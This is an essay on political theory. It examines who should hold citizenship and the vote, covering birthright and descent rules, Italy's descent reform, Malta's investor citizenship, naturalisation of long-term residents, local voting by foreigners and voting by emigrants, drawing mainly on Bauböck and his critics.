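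Residence is the most obvious criterion. Several years of daily life in a country are good evidence of a stake, and when a new state forms through secession or break-up, its government normally makes citizens of the people who live there. If residence were the only rule, however, emigrants who intend to return would lose their citizenship. The rule would also exclude from citizenship people who, as Bauböck notes, move too often to meet the residence requirement of any country they live in. For adults who arrive and stay, residence serves mainly as a ground for naturalisation.

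### Birth during a short visit

The birthplace rule gives citizenship even to a child whose mother was only travelling in the country when she gave birth. Bauböck observed in 2008 that an American citizen born this way may grow up entirely in another country and still have a lifelong right to live, work and vote in the United States. He dislikes the campaigns against "anchor babies" as hostile to immigrants, but he thinks they have a sound core, because it is hard to justify giving this child an unconditional right to immigrate when the state denies it to others who grew up in comparable circumstances. Bauböck also points out that citizenship may bring burdens, since a country with a military draft could require her to risk her life for a place to which she has no genuine link.

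The same rule leaves out children who arrive shortly after birth. Two brothers in Houston might share a bedroom and go to the same school, but if the elder was brought from Honduras at ten months and the younger was born in Houston, only the younger is a citizen. As Bauböck describes American law, the elder has to wait until he is eighteen to apply to naturalise, and his right to stay is insecure in the meantime. A rule based purely on descent would exclude both brothers.

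Bauböck recommends combining the rules. Children born to settled immigrants would become citizens at birth, and those who immigrate early in childhood would acquire citizenship by a simple procedure. He modelled this procedure on Sweden's, which at the time allowed a parent to obtain citizenship for a child by declaration after three years in the country. The traveller's baby would not become a citizen under these rules and would have her parents' citizenship instead.

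### The birthright case in the United States

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that would have ended automatic citizenship for children born in the United States if the mother was in the country unlawfully or only temporarily, and the father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Parents sued and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026). CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order* reports that six justices found the order unlawful, and five of them held that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The sixth, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, relied on federal law instead.

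The dispute was over the requirement that a child be "subject to the jurisdiction" of the United States. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, took this to mean subject to the country's power to govern, which covers almost everyone in its territory except foreign diplomats and, in the nineteenth century, members of Indian tribes. He traced the rule to English common law. If a foreign woman landed in Britain, gave birth and left with the baby the next day, her allegiance to the king ended but her child remained a British subject. The rule even covered the children of Roma people, although British law barred the Roma from the country on pain of imprisonment or death.

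The government wanted to limit citizenship to children whose parents had their permanent home, or domicile, in the United States. Roberts found little support for this in the history. The word "domicile" came up in only one speech when Congress debated the citizenship clause, and a domicile test would have made citizenship uncertain when Congress wanted to settle the question for good.

Dissenting in *Trump v. Barbara*, Justice Gorsuch (2026) objected that the common-law rule came from feudal times and had more to do with being a subject than with being a citizen. He proposed asking instead whether the parents "have made this place their home" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *In birthright citizenship opinions a major constitutional disagreement*). In the same case, Justice Alito (2026) complained that the decision makes citizens of the children of "birth tourists", women who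 travel to the country only to give birth.

Gorsuch's question is a better test for a stake than the majority's, because a home is evidence of a future in the country. The majority's rule is closer to the all-subjected principle, applied only at the moment of birth. Under that rule, a child is a citizen for life because the United States governs and protects her when she is born. But the majority had to decide a separate question, whether the Constitution permits Gorsuch's test.

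But Trump's order based citizenship on the parents' immigration status rather than on where they had made their home. It would have denied citizenship to a girl born in Chicago to a mother who had lived there for fifteen years without papers, even though the girl would probably have grown up there. A boy born to a permanent resident who was about to leave for good would still have been a citizen. The order would have excluded some children of tourists, but also a great many children with an obvious stake.

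The history in the majority opinion also supports Bauböck's argument about politicians. Before the Civil War, Southern states abandoned the common-law rule to deny citizenship to black Americans. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, this left almost half a million free black people in the South as little more than strangers. In *Dred Scott* (1857) the same court extended the exclusion to the whole country, and the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment wanted to prevent any later legislature from reopening the question. A crude rule that gives citizenship to some travellers' babies may be worth keeping where people in power have used finer distinctions to deny it to others.

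Bauböck wrote in 2008 that the Fourteenth Amendment was about former slaves and had nothing to do with immigration, and he gave this as a reason not to treat it as a model. The congressional record that the U.S. Supreme Court cites makes his historical claim doubtful. Senator Lyman Trumbull sponsored the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which the amendment was meant to secure. When opponents warned that the act would make citizens of children born in the country to Chinese and Roma parents, he agreed that it would.

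Five of the nine justices support the constitutional holding. After the ruling, Trump called on Congress to end birthright citizenship and insisted that this required no constitutional amendment, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Blocking Trump Birthright Citizen Attack a 'Real Relief'*. As long as the majority's reading stands, a statute with the same terms as the order would fail for the same reason. The moderate version that Bauböck prefers, with a condition about how long the parents have lived in the country, would very likely fail too.

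### Descent without end

A citizen's child born abroad often has a real stake in the parent's country. The family may go back, and until then the child depends on parents whose rights and plans are partly tied to that country. The problem arises when citizenship still passes by descent after everyone in the family has stopped thinking of returning. Bauböck reports that in 2008 seven of the fifteen older members of the European Union, and all twelve that had joined since 2004, let emigrants pass on their nationality from generation to generation without anyone having to live in the country. He thought many of those who claimed it mainly wanted a European passport.

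Bauböck proposes that citizenship by descent should stop after the emigrants' children. Suppose a man leaves Portugal for Brazil. His daughter, born in São Paulo, would be Portuguese for life. Her son, also born in Brazil, would be Portuguese only if she had lived in Portugal before his birth. In that case she would count as an emigrant herself when she left again, and the count of generations would restart with her. Bauböck prefers this rule to withdrawing citizenship from people who already have it, because a grandson who was never a citizen loses nothing.

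Spiro thinks the cut-off will exclude people with the sort of stake Bauböck describes. In some emigrant communities, parents send children born abroad to the home country for school. Other descendants return for good. He also infers a real interest in membership from the effort emigrants make to keep it. Danes and Dutch people who naturalise in the United States gain a passport about as useful as the one they had, but many have campaigned to keep their old citizenship, apparently so that they can pass it on. India gives members of its diaspora a status with most of the advantages of citizenship but not the vote, yet some are demanding full citizenship. Spiro argues that people who stand to gain so little materially must want membership for its own sake.

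Spiro adds that a person's well-being can depend on a community's flourishing only if she identifies with that community. On that view, an emigrant's grandchild who feels Indian may have a greater stake in India than an indifferent resident of Delhi.

Bauböck replies that the strength of a preference does not establish a stake. He would rather rely on facts, such as having lived in the country or depending on a parent or partner who has, because preferences for a citizenship are usually partly instrumental. He also finds it odd that Spiro credits people outside a territory with a strong interest in its self-government but doubts that people inside have one. Elsewhere in his response, Spiro says this interest is lower on average among citizens abroad.

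The campaigns show that some emigrants care about citizenship, but they show much less about the grandchildren, who did not campaign. Schooling is a better argument, because a girl who spent six years at a school in Lisbon has lived there herself, which is the kind of fact Bauböck counts. His rule would still have denied her citizenship at birth if neither parent had ever lived in Portugal. He could reply that wrongly excluding someone is easier to repair than wrongly including her, because she may naturalise later through residence, whereas citizenship given to someone without a stake lasts all her life and may pass to her children. But she can naturalise through residence only if Portugal lets her in, and without a Portuguese passport she has no right to enter.

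### Italy's limits on descent

Until March 2025 Italy had one of the most generous descent rules in the world. People could claim citizenship if they could trace an unbroken line to an ancestor who was alive and Italian after unification in 1861, and many people in Brazil and Argentina did. The government reported that the number of Italian citizens living abroad had risen from about 4.6 million in 2014 to 6.4 million in 2024, and that more than 60,000 citizenship cases were pending in the courts.

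Decree-law 36 of 28 March 2025, which parliament amended and confirmed in May as Law 74, ended this. Someone born abroad with another citizenship now counts as Italian by descent only in certain cases. For example, they qualify if a parent or grandparent has only Italian citizenship, or had only Italian citizenship at death. They also qualify if a parent lived in Italy as an Italian citizen for at least two continuous years before they were born. People who had applied by 27 March 2025 remained under the old rules.

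The condition about a parent's residence is very close to Bauböck's proposal. The condition about exclusive citizenship is harder to defend from a stakeholder perspective. Two women in Buenos Aires might have grandfathers who left Calabria on the same ship and families who have never gone back. If one grandfather became an Argentine citizen and the other did not, only the second man's granddaughter qualifies, although both women have equally close ties to Italy. The law is also more generous than Bauböck would be, since it includes the grandchildren of emigrants even if neither parent returned.

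He would probably object to how the law treats people already born. Under it, those outside the exceptions are deemed never to have acquired Italian citizenship, even if the earlier law made them Italian from birth and they had merely not asked for recognition. To someone born in 1980 this looks more like deprivation, although the government could describe it as non-acquisition. A court in Turin raised the concern about deprivation in June 2025 when it referred the law to Italy's Constitutional Court.

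Other Italian judges had challenged the old law from the opposite side, arguing that citizenship with no generational limit included people with no real connection to Italy. In judgment 142 of July 2025, the Constitutional Court declined to impose a limit. It reasoned that the law could require a connection in many ways, such as a number of generations or a period of residence, and that parliament had to choose among them. The court seems right about how much a genuine-link standard can settle, since judges can see that a great-great-grandchild's link may be very thin but cannot derive a limit of two or three generations from the idea of a link.

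### Citizenship for sale

Purchase is the weakest proxy for a stake. A payment shows that somebody has money and wants a passport. A test based on payment excludes a cleaner who has worked in the country for ten years and includes an investor who may never stay there. An investor's fortunes can depend on a country, but she can sell her shares and leave. Bauböck has also rejected contributions as a basis for membership because they vary with people's wealth.

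Bauböck also argues that although governments have a monopoly on producing citizenship, the value of the citizenship they sell depends entirely on whether other governments recognise it. A seller therefore profits from its neighbours' willingness to admit the holder. He sees this as part of a wider trend of states using citizenship as an instrument, which creates opportunities for individuals to abuse it. Another example he gives is governments restricting the birthplace rule to discourage immigration.

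Malta sold citizenship openly. Under the version of its programme that began in 2020, a foreigner could become a citizen by paying the government 600,000 euros after three years of legal residence, or 750,000 euros after one. Applicants also had to buy or rent a home and give 10,000 euros to a charity or similar body. They could be legal residents without living in Malta, which required them to be physically present only to give their biometric data and take the oath of allegiance. Becoming Maltese citizens also made them citizens of the European Union, with a right to live in its twenty-six other countries.

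The European Commission took Malta to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In October 2024 Anthony Collins, the Advocate General advising the judges, recommended dismissing the case. He thought that neither EU law nor *Nottebohm* required a genuine link between a state and its citizens. In April 2025 the judges ruled against Malta. They held that nationality rests on a special relationship of solidarity and good faith between a state and its citizens, with reciprocal rights and duties, and that a state cannot establish it through a transaction. In their view Malta had commercialised Union citizenship and damaged the trust that mutual recognition between member states depends on.

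The result is what the stakeholder principle would recommend, and the concern for other member states resembles Bauböck's requirement that a citizenship law take neighbouring polities into account. But the judges objected to a scheme that exchanged citizenship for fixed payments, and they treated the applicants' absence as evidence of that exchange. They did not adopt a general genuine-link test. Under Italy's old law, a man in São Paulo whose great-grandfather came from Naples could obtain the same Union citizenship without ever having visited Europe, and nothing in the judgment clearly prohibits that. He would have paid only some fees, but his link to Italy might have been no stronger than an investor's link to Malta.

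## Long-term residents without citizenship

Under the stakeholder principle, a cleaner who has lived in Valletta for ten years has a claim to Maltese citizenship, because her life now depends on how well the country governs itself. It is less clear whether she should have to apply for it, what conditions Malta may set, and whether she should be allowed to vote in national elections if she prefers to remain a foreigner.

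A long-term resident of Malta without Maltese citizenship may be a citizen of another country. That country must take her back, but its parliament has no power over Maltese hospitals or employers. Time matters because leaving becomes harder. After six months she could have left and lost little, but now she would leave behind her friends and her job, and her children might barely speak the language of the country they were "returning" to.

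Spiro doubts that long residence always gives people a stake in a country's self-government. Members of some diaspora communities deal mostly with one another and feel closest to the country they came from. As long as the state keeps order and leaves them alone, he argues, they may have no interest in governing it. But whether the state leaves them alone depends on who governs it. A new majority could close their schools or cancel their residence permits, and without votes they could do little to stop it.

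### Naturalisation as an entitlement

Bauböck concludes that long-term residents should be entitled to naturalise. Under a discretionary system, an official may refuse an applicant who meets every published condition, perhaps because he doubts her loyalty. If naturalisation is an entitlement, a refused applicant can go to court and prove how long she has lived in the country. Bauböck regards every condition other than residence as suspect, and he cites Carens's arguments against even language tests and criminal record checks.

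A language test does not measure a person's stake in a community. A cook who has worked for twenty years in a Cantonese restaurant in Lyon may speak poor French, but his pension depends on the French state as much as that of a colleague who speaks it well. Criminal record checks raise a similar difficulty. Two young men may have grown up in the same neighbourhood, one of them having arrived in the country at the age of three. If a court convicts both of the same burglary, only the one who immigrated risks losing his chance of citizenship.

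This is in some tension with Bauböck's view that voters need enough linguistic ability to understand what candidates stand for, which a government could cite in defence of its language test. But he also thinks a democratic state has a duty to develop the capacities its citizens need. The need for linguistic ability is therefore a reason to offer the cook free French classes, but a weak reason to refuse him citizenship, particularly if he follows French politics in a Chinese newspaper.

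Bauböck does not say how many years of residence a state may require, and he wants legislators to have some leeway. A five-year rule and a fifteen-year rule both rely on residence alone, but under the second an immigrant could raise a child almost to adulthood before she could vote on the child's schools. Fifteen years seems too long if dependence is what matters, but the stakeholder principle does not determine whether the requirement should be five years or seven.

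### Social membership

Carens and the Spanish legal scholar Ruth Rubio-Marín reach similar conclusions from the idea of *social membership*. On this view, immigrants become members of a society by living in it, as they work, make friends and send their children to school. Officials cannot sensibly measure friendships, so Carens uses length of residence as a proxy for social membership. He thinks a person who has stayed enough years has a moral claim to citizenship, whatever else is true of her.

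One of his examples is Margaret Grimmond, who was born in the United States and moved to Scotland as a small child. At eighty she went on holiday to Australia with a newly issued American passport. When she came back, British officials told her she had no right to stay and gave her four weeks to leave. Hardly anyone would want to test her English or her knowledge of British history before accepting that she belonged in Scotland.

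Carens writes that he and Bauböck largely agree about who should have citizenship, and that he just prefers the term "social membership". But a stake is a relation to a particular polity, so Bauböck can consider separately a migrant's stake in her city, her country of residence and her country of origin. "Society" is a vaguer term, and someone who has lived in Glasgow for years is plausibly a member of Glaswegian, Scottish and British society at once.

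The theories support each other most clearly for irregular migrants. Carens argues that these migrants should have much the same legal rights as permanent residents, with some qualifications, though he calls himself somewhat of an outlier on this. A woman who has raised her children in Chicago for fifteen years depends on the United States whether or not she entered lawfully. Governments reply that recognising her claim would reward her for breaking the law. Carens answers that the state's right to deport someone weakens with time, because uprooting them does more harm the longer they have stayed.

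### Automatic or chosen citizenship

Defenders of citizenship for long-term residents disagree about whether residents should have to apply for it. Rubio-Marín, in *Immigration as a Democratic Challenge* (2000), argues that permanent residents should become citizens automatically after a set number of years, without a test or an oath. People born in a country become citizens without anyone seeking their consent, and she sees no reason to require more from immigrants who live permanently under the same laws. An automatic rule would also include people who have not applied, such as the many Europeans in Britain who, like Valentini, saw no need for British citizenship before the 2016 referendum.

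The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra reconstructs an argument of Dahl's that supports the same conclusion. A government must give equal consideration to the interests of everyone bound by its laws. Each adult is the best judge of her own interests unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. All adults who live under the laws should therefore take part in making them, except those who are just passing through or lack the mental capacity. Strictly speaking, this argument establishes a right to vote, and it leads to automatic citizenship only in countries that restrict voting to citizens.

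Helder de Schutter and Lea Ypi go further in *Mandatory Citizenship for Immigrants* (2015), arguing that long-term residents should not be allowed to refuse citizenship. They think it unfair that immigrants can choose whether to accept the obligations of citizenship when people born in the country cannot. For example, a court may summon a native-born baker for jury service, while a competitor who has lived in the town just as long avoids it by remaining a foreigner. They also argue that people who persistently affect one another's lives should share democratic institutions.

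Bauböck objects that de Schutter and Ypi consider each state in isolation. Most immigrants already belong to another state, and a second citizenship has consequences beyond the country that grants it. The United States, for instance, taxes its citizens wherever they live. If it naturalised a French engineer automatically after ten years in Boston, she would have to file American tax returns for the rest of her life, even after going home to Lyon. The Austrian monarchy used to naturalise foreigners automatically after ten years' residence but gave up the practice in 1833 after their countries of origin protested.

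Bauböck's other reason is that a state's citizenship normally lasts for life and passes to the next generation. He thinks an adult should therefore acquire it only if she has said that she wants to. Ten years in Boston give the engineer a stake in the United States and therefore a claim to its citizenship, but she may have good reasons not to use it. For example, she may have always intended to go back to France.

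This can be reconciled with giving babies citizenship automatically, since a baby needs a citizenship and cannot choose one, while an adult immigrant usually has one already. Bauböck's exceptions fit this explanation quite well. He accepts automatic citizenship for the residents of a new state, since the state they belonged to may no longer exist. He also thinks a country could be right to naturalise a stateless person automatically after long residence, since she is extremely vulnerable without citizenship.

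Spiro disputes the value Bauböck places on applying for citizenship. When naturalisation usually meant giving up one's old citizenship, applying was reasonable evidence of commitment to the new country. Now that many states accept multiple citizenship, applicants give up much less, so applying is much weaker evidence. Spiro cites research on long-time residents who naturalised only when they were about to retire to their country of origin, to make sure they could come back.

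Some of these retirees apply for citizenship when they are about to leave the country, which is a problem for the claim that applicants declare an intention to join the community. It is less of a problem for the rest of Bauböck's position. He bases their claim to citizenship on the decades they have already spent in the country, so the application only has to show their consent, not their feelings.

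A legislature could also make citizenship automatic and let people decline it. French law does something like this for children born in France to foreign parents, who become citizens at around the age of majority but may refuse. If France extended the rule to long-term adult residents, people who forget to apply or are afraid to would become citizens, and those who don't want citizenship could still refuse it. De Schutter and Ypi would still object that immigrants could escape obligations that natives cannot. Bauböck might object that people who stay silent have not clearly chosen citizenship, though he would presumably prefer this rule to a mandatory one.

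### The antinomy of incorporation

Owen calls this conflict the *antinomy of incorporation*. According to *Transnational Citizenship and Political Participation* (2011), there are compelling arguments both for making naturalisation mandatory for permanent residents and for leaving it to their choice. If citizenship is voluntary and only citizens vote, some people will spend their lives under laws they have no say in, which the philosopher Michael Walzer described as a form of tyranny by citizens. Mandatory naturalisation, however, means that the state imposes a lifelong status on people who do not want it.

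Owen avoids having to choose by separating citizenship from the vote. Long-term residents would decide for themselves whether to naturalise, but they would vote in national elections either way. Only citizens would vote on constitutional questions, such as a referendum on who can acquire citizenship.

He supports this with an argument by the political theorist Oliviero Angeli about how much of a resident's life the law shapes. The law determines whether a foreign nurse may practise her profession, what her tenancy contract can contain, and how she and her husband divide their property if they divorce. People disagree little about some laws, such as which side of the road to drive on, but deeply about many others, and a nurse without a vote has to live by what others decide. Citizens may do their best to consider her interests, but they are likely to know less about them than she does.

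Bauböck holds that only citizens should have the power to elect and remove a democratic government. He could say that a resident who is entitled to naturalise and declines has chosen to go without a vote. This is a fair answer to someone who could become a citizen by filling in a form, but much less fair to someone who would have to renounce her original citizenship, and with it an unconditional right to go back and look after her parents. Owen adds that if residents could vote without naturalising, they would have one less practical reason to apply, so those who did apply would consent more freely.

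His proposal does not address the unequal obligations that trouble de Schutter and Ypi, since a resident could vote for parliament and still not serve on juries. The line between constitutional and ordinary questions is also hard to draw in some countries. The British Parliament can change the constitution by ordinary statute, so foreigners who helped to elect it would still have a share in constitutional decisions.

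New Zealand comes closest to what Owen proposes. According to Bauböck, very few democracies let all foreigners who meet a residence requirement vote in national elections, and New Zealand has the most inclusive rule. Permanent residents can vote for its parliament after living there for a year, though only citizens can stand as candidates. Permanent residents could also vote in the 1993 referendum that replaced the country's electoral system, so New Zealand goes further than Owen would. New Zealand shows that a state can give foreigners a national vote and still keep citizenship as a separate status that people apply for.

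### Why residence is enough in a city

Local voting rights for foreigners are much more common. In 2018 Bauböck counted twelve countries in the European Union that let foreign residents vote in local elections whatever their nationality. Norway, Iceland, several Swiss cantons and a significant number of Latin American states did the same. Denmark, Sweden and Slovakia also let foreign residents vote in regional elections. European Union law also requires every member state to give the local vote to residents who are citizens of other member states. Elsewhere the rules depend on nationality. Portugal and Spain gave the local vote to citizens of certain countries that offered the same in return, and Britain gave it to Irish and Commonwealth citizens.

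Bauböck thinks every city should include all its residents, and only them, as citizens, without requiring them to apply. He points out that a city mainly provides services to the people who live there and, unlike a state, does not have to protect its citizens abroad. A bus route serves a family from Manila just as well as a family that has lived on the same street for a century, so he sees no legitimate municipal purpose in treating them differently. Lawful residents of a state also have a human right to move freely within it, and a city cannot turn them away. People move in and out of cities far more than states, because the smaller a territory is, the more often people cross its borders.

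The objections to automatic naturalisation have little force at the city level. A woman who becomes a citizen of Oslo by moving there does not risk losing another citizenship or take on obligations that would still bind her abroad, and her membership ends when she moves away.

National law can prevent foreign residents from voting in local elections. In 1990 the German Constitutional Court struck down local voting rights for foreigners, ruling that the German people must be the same at every level of government. Austria's court reasoned similarly in 2004. Bauböck replies that both countries already let citizens of other European Union states vote locally, so their electorates already differ between levels. He also thinks that a state's citizens dominate a city's citizens if they impose their own membership rule on the city. But he would not let a city choose its own rule either, because long-established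 residents could then vote to exclude newcomers. The electorate would be deciding who belongs to it, and he wants a principle of membership to prevent that circularity.

The free cities of medieval Italy and Germany controlled entry with walls and gates, and people generally acquired citizenship in them by birth or naturalisation. The empires around them had loosely controlled frontiers and treated everyone inside as subjects. Modern states adopted both border control and citizenship by birth, which allowed cities to open themselves to anyone the state had admitted. Walzer feared that if states gave up control of their borders, neighbourhoods would turn themselves into little fortresses.

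Spiro thinks that Bauböck treats local citizenship as inferior to national citizenship. He argues that, if anything, people have a more obvious stake in their city than in their country, because they rely on its police, fire service and schools every day. A city also doesn't need a birthright rule to last, since many families stay in one place for generations without one. He imagines a European who has lived in New York for years, loves the city and hates the United States. Her attachment to New York is genuine and doesn't depend on any attachment to the country.

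Bauböck can accept most of this. He acknowledges that people passing through a very diverse city know its institutions existed before they arrived and will remain after they leave, and he expects voting to strengthen their sense of having a stake. But he thinks they will think less far ahead than people who have decided to naturalise. Cities can manage with this because the states around them have a more stable citizenry. In 2015 Bauböck described birthright and residence as two parts of one system, in which each limits the exclusions caused by the other and everyone is a citizen of both a state and a local community.

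This explains why states and cities need different rules for membership, but it explains less well why foreigners should vote only for the city council. National parliaments also provide services to residents, and in a centralised country they may decide more about a child's school than the mayor does. If the family from Manila should have a say about the bus route because they use it, the same reason seems to give them a say about the hospital. Bauböck's reasons for including foreigners in local elections therefore lend some support to Owen's proposal to include them in national ones.

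Some theorists explain the difference between cities and states by how people live together in them. The American philosopher Iris Marion Young described city life as "the being together of strangers". Neighbours in a large city share trams and rubbish collections without sharing a religion or a history or, often, knowing one another's names, so the city does not need to require loyalty from newcomers. That seems true of London or New York, although most citizens of a large state are strangers to one another too.

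City membership also has limits. New York issues identity cards to residents regardless of their immigration status, and a card may help them open a bank account or deal with the city police, but it does not protect them from federal immigration officers. Because a city cannot decide who may enter or remain in the country, local citizenship is most secure for foreigners whose right to stay is already well protected.

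### Temporary and highly mobile migrants

At the other end of the scale are people who hardly live in the country. Dahl considered an American tourist who arrives in Paris the day before a French election. He first said that the tourist should not vote because he was unqualified. But a tourist may have studied French politics for years, and Dahl concluded that the better reason was that the tourist would help make laws and then leave before he had to live under them.

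Temporary workers fall between tourists and settled immigrants. Bauböck notes that the law may restrict their freedom considerably, especially if they cannot move around as freely as long-term residents, and he wants governments to protect their rights accordingly. Carens largely agrees but thinks Bauböck does not address a dispute about what those rights should be. States decide who counts as a tourist or a temporary worker, and they use these categories to determine who may take a job, claim benefits or stay. Many writers defend sharp differences between the rights of temporary and permanent residents, so Bauböck would need an argument against them.

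Suppose a woman from Morocco spends five months each year picking strawberries in southern Spain. After fifteen seasons she has spent more than six years there, but her house and her children are in Morocco. Her income depends on Spanish labour law, so she needs its protection and a way to complain about her employer. Her long-term prospects still seem to depend more on Morocco, which makes her claim to Spanish citizenship weaker than that of someone who has lived in Seville for six years without a break.

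Her case would be different if she wanted to settle and Spain sent her home each autumn to prevent it. A state could then use foreign labour for decades without ever having to admit that any of the workers had acquired a stake. As with Miller's Francophile, the state would be preventing people from forming the tie that gives them a claim. Legislators could reduce the problem by counting all the time a person has spent in the country, including years on temporary permits, and by letting workers who return repeatedly apply to stay.

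Bauböck concedes that his distinction between national and local membership works only while most people remain in the country where they were born. If frequent migration became normal worldwide, citizenship by birth would lose its legitimacy, and he expects citizens would feel much less connected to earlier and later generations. Spiro accepts that most people still don't migrate, but he thinks national citizenship could be in trouble long before everyone does.

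For now, such people depend on rules that vary from country to country. A nurse from Manila who works for four years each in Dublin, Stockholm and Oslo can take part in local elections in all three cities, but she leaves each country before she qualifies for its citizenship. After twelve years in Europe, the only national elections she can vote in are those of the Philippines.

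## Citizens abroad and the right to vote

The nurse can vote in Philippine elections because the Philippines, like most democracies, allows *external voting*, which is voting by citizens who live outside the country. Hardly anyone objects when the voter is a student spending a year in Lisbon, since she will soon return to live under the laws of the parliament she helped elect. The dispute is about *expatriates*, who have settled abroad permanently or for a long time.

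Until the Second World War few countries allowed external voting. In 2007 Bauböck cited a count of nearly a hundred countries, taken from a preview of a handbook by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that compares electoral laws. The published handbook listed 115 countries and territories, and the number has since risen well above 120. The figure depends on whether one includes countries that let only soldiers and diplomats vote from abroad, or that make emigrants travel home to vote. Greece and Turkey still made emigrants travel home in 2007, and their political parties chartered buses and planes for supporters. Both countries have since opened polling stations abroad.

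Some governments gave citizens abroad the vote to reward soldiers after a war, and some new democracies did so to include people who had left under a dictatorship. Most often, according to Bauböck, governments had accepted that their emigrants were not coming back and wanted to keep their money and loyalty. These motives explain why the practice spread, but they do not show that emigrants ought to have the vote.

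Human rights law also leaves the matter open. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to vote, but it obliges a state to secure that right only for people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Some national constitutions go further. In 1989 the Austrian Constitutional Court struck down a law that reserved national elections for residents, because under the constitution the "federal people" elect parliament, and the court had always taken that term to mean all citizens. Bauböck complains that the judges never asked why people who do not live under Austrian laws should help to make them.

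### Voting on other people's laws

In *Should Expatriates Vote?* (2005), López-Guerra starts from Dahl's argument that everyone living under a state's laws should have a say in them, and argues that people who don't live under those laws should not. A Mexican who has lived in Chicago for thirty years can help elect a president who closes hospitals in Oaxaca that she will never need. Her vote also makes the votes of people in Oaxaca count for less. López-Guerra thinks nationality and culture are bad reasons both for excluding foreign residents and for including citizens who have left.

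He would let people who are only temporarily abroad keep the vote. It is less clear whether he thinks states must exclude the rest or only that they may. Bauböck reads him as saying that states may exclude them, but Owen quotes him as writing that giving political rights to all residents "requires the exclusion of long-term expatriates".

One reply is that some laws still apply to emigrants, as American tax law does. Before Congress extended the vote to civilians overseas in 1975, campaigners sent its members tea bags as a reminder of the Boston Tea Party. But Bauböck doubts that states should tax or conscript people who live elsewhere, and most do not. Basing the right to vote on taxation would therefore include Americans in Paris but exclude most other emigrants.

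Owen (2011), in *Transnational Citizenship and Rights of Political Participation*, makes a broader objection. He imagines two brothers who are citizens of the same state, one living there and one abroad. Different laws govern their daily lives, but the state can change the legal position of both. For example, when the British government proposed a flat-rate pension only for citizens living in Britain, the decision bound a retired bricklayer in Spain by excluding him. Owen concludes that living in a country is sufficient but not necessary for being subject to its authority.

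He admits that this argument is limited. The bricklayer is subject to British decisions about citizens only because he is still a citizen. If Britain withdrew citizenship from everyone who settled abroad, those decisions would no longer apply to him. The argument therefore needs a separate reason why emigrants should remain citizens.

Bauböck thinks many emigrants should be able to vote because they still have a stake in the country they left. He adds that, on a strictly territorial view, a state would have to cancel emigrants' citizenship and impose citizenship on immigrants. This doesn't seem to follow, because a state could let emigrants keep their passports and their right to return while taking away their vote, which is roughly what Bauböck recommends for their children.

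Refugees are a harder case for López-Guerra. When Bosnia and Herzegovina held its first postwar elections in 1996, several hundred thousand war refugees were still abroad. Under the Dayton peace agreement, people would normally vote in the town or district where the prewar census of 1991 had counted them. If only current residents had voted, the armies that expelled people from a town would also have removed them from its electorate. López-Guerra replies that the causes of migration are irrelevant, because elections exist to create a government for the governed. Bauböck answers that excluding refugees on these grounds would give future armies an incentive to expel people.

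Bauböck seems right about this, but the argument applies only to people who might still return. He accepts that refugees who have decided to stay abroad are in much the same position as other emigrants.

### Emigrants and their children

Bauböck thinks a country may give ordinary emigrants the vote but does not have to. For example, a woman who grew up in Portugal and moved to Luxembourg at thirty may have parents in a Portuguese nursing home and plan to retire to the house where she was born. He thinks Portugal could deny her the vote, but he calls including her good policy because it costs little extra once the country has opened polling stations for students and diplomats.

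Bauböck is stricter about her son, who was born in Luxembourg and has never lived in Portugal. He thinks the son should have Portuguese citizenship, because the son may one day want to move there or need help from a Portuguese consulate. But these are potential interests, and Bauböck thinks the right to vote should rest on interests that are active now. The son should therefore get the vote only after living in Portugal for some time.

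Bauböck objects to letting the son decide, because people who bother to vote can have motives other than an interest in Portugal. He borrows the term "long-distance nationalism" from the historian Benedict Anderson, who observed that emigrant communities sometimes support extreme policies in a homeland whose wars they will not have to fight. Bauböck adds that other emigrant communities have supported peace settlements and transitions to democracy, so he does not treat this as an argument against emigrants in general.

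The distinction between generations of emigrants can be arbitrary. If the son had been born in Porto and left at six months, he would count as a first-generation emigrant, even though he would remember no more of Portugal than he does now. Requiring a minimum period of residence after early childhood would treat the two cases alike.

Owen thinks that Bauböck's own principle does more than permit states to let emigrants vote. Bauböck writes that people with stakes in several countries need a vote in each to control the governments that will shape their future, and Owen takes this to imply a presumption that first-generation emigrants should be able to vote. He allows that a state may override the presumption, for example if including these emigrants would threaten its ability to govern itself.

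Owen proposes that the right to vote should depend on the kind of vote. He distinguishes *protective* reasons for political participation, which concern defending oneself against those in power, from *expressive* reasons, which concern belonging to a community. Foreign residents mainly have protective reasons, so they need a say in ordinary legislation. Emigrants have some protective reasons but mostly expressive ones. Owen concludes that emigrants must be able to vote in constitutional referendums. They also have a fairly strong claim to vote for a president and a weaker claim to vote for a parliament, since most of the laws it passes will not affect them. They may join political parties in their home country but have no claim to found one or to sit in parliament.

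This division works best where a president mainly represents the country and parliament makes the laws. It is less helpful where the president also sets taxes and appoints the ministers who run the schools, because emigrants would have their strongest claim to vote in the election that matters most to residents.

### Who decides whether emigrants vote

Bauböck leaves it to each democracy to decide whether its emigrants may vote. But putting this question to a vote raises the boundary problem again, because it is unclear who is entitled to determine whether expatriates have the vote and on what terms. Owen (2017) calls this form of the problem the *arbitrary demos problem*. If only residents decide, they have already treated emigrants as outsiders. If emigrants vote too, residents can complain that people who may have no right to vote have voted to give themselves that right.

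Owen's solution is that all adult citizens, wherever they live, should take part in making the law on who may vote. That law determines what it means to be a citizen, so he thinks a citizen who has no part in making it is under alien rule. The state may still save money by requiring emigrants to come home to vote. The citizens could also vote to exclude emigrants from ordinary elections, and emigrants who were outvoted would still have had a say in that decision.

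In 2007, Bauböck had already argued that emigrants must be represented in any decision to take away their vote, though only people who already have the vote can decide to extend it to them. He also thinks a state should generally not withdraw a vote that emigrants have used for years, even if it had no duty to grant it. This protects the expectations of emigrants who can already vote, but it lets the existing electorate deny other emigrants the vote without consulting them, which Owen finds arbitrary.

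Owen's rule has a problem because it relies on the state's list of citizens. Under Italy's old descent law, the rule would have let a man in São Paulo whose great-grandfather left Naples help decide whether people like him may vote in Italy. The rule therefore gives a fair result only if roughly the right people are already citizens, so legislators would have to settle how far citizenship passes by descent before applying the rule.

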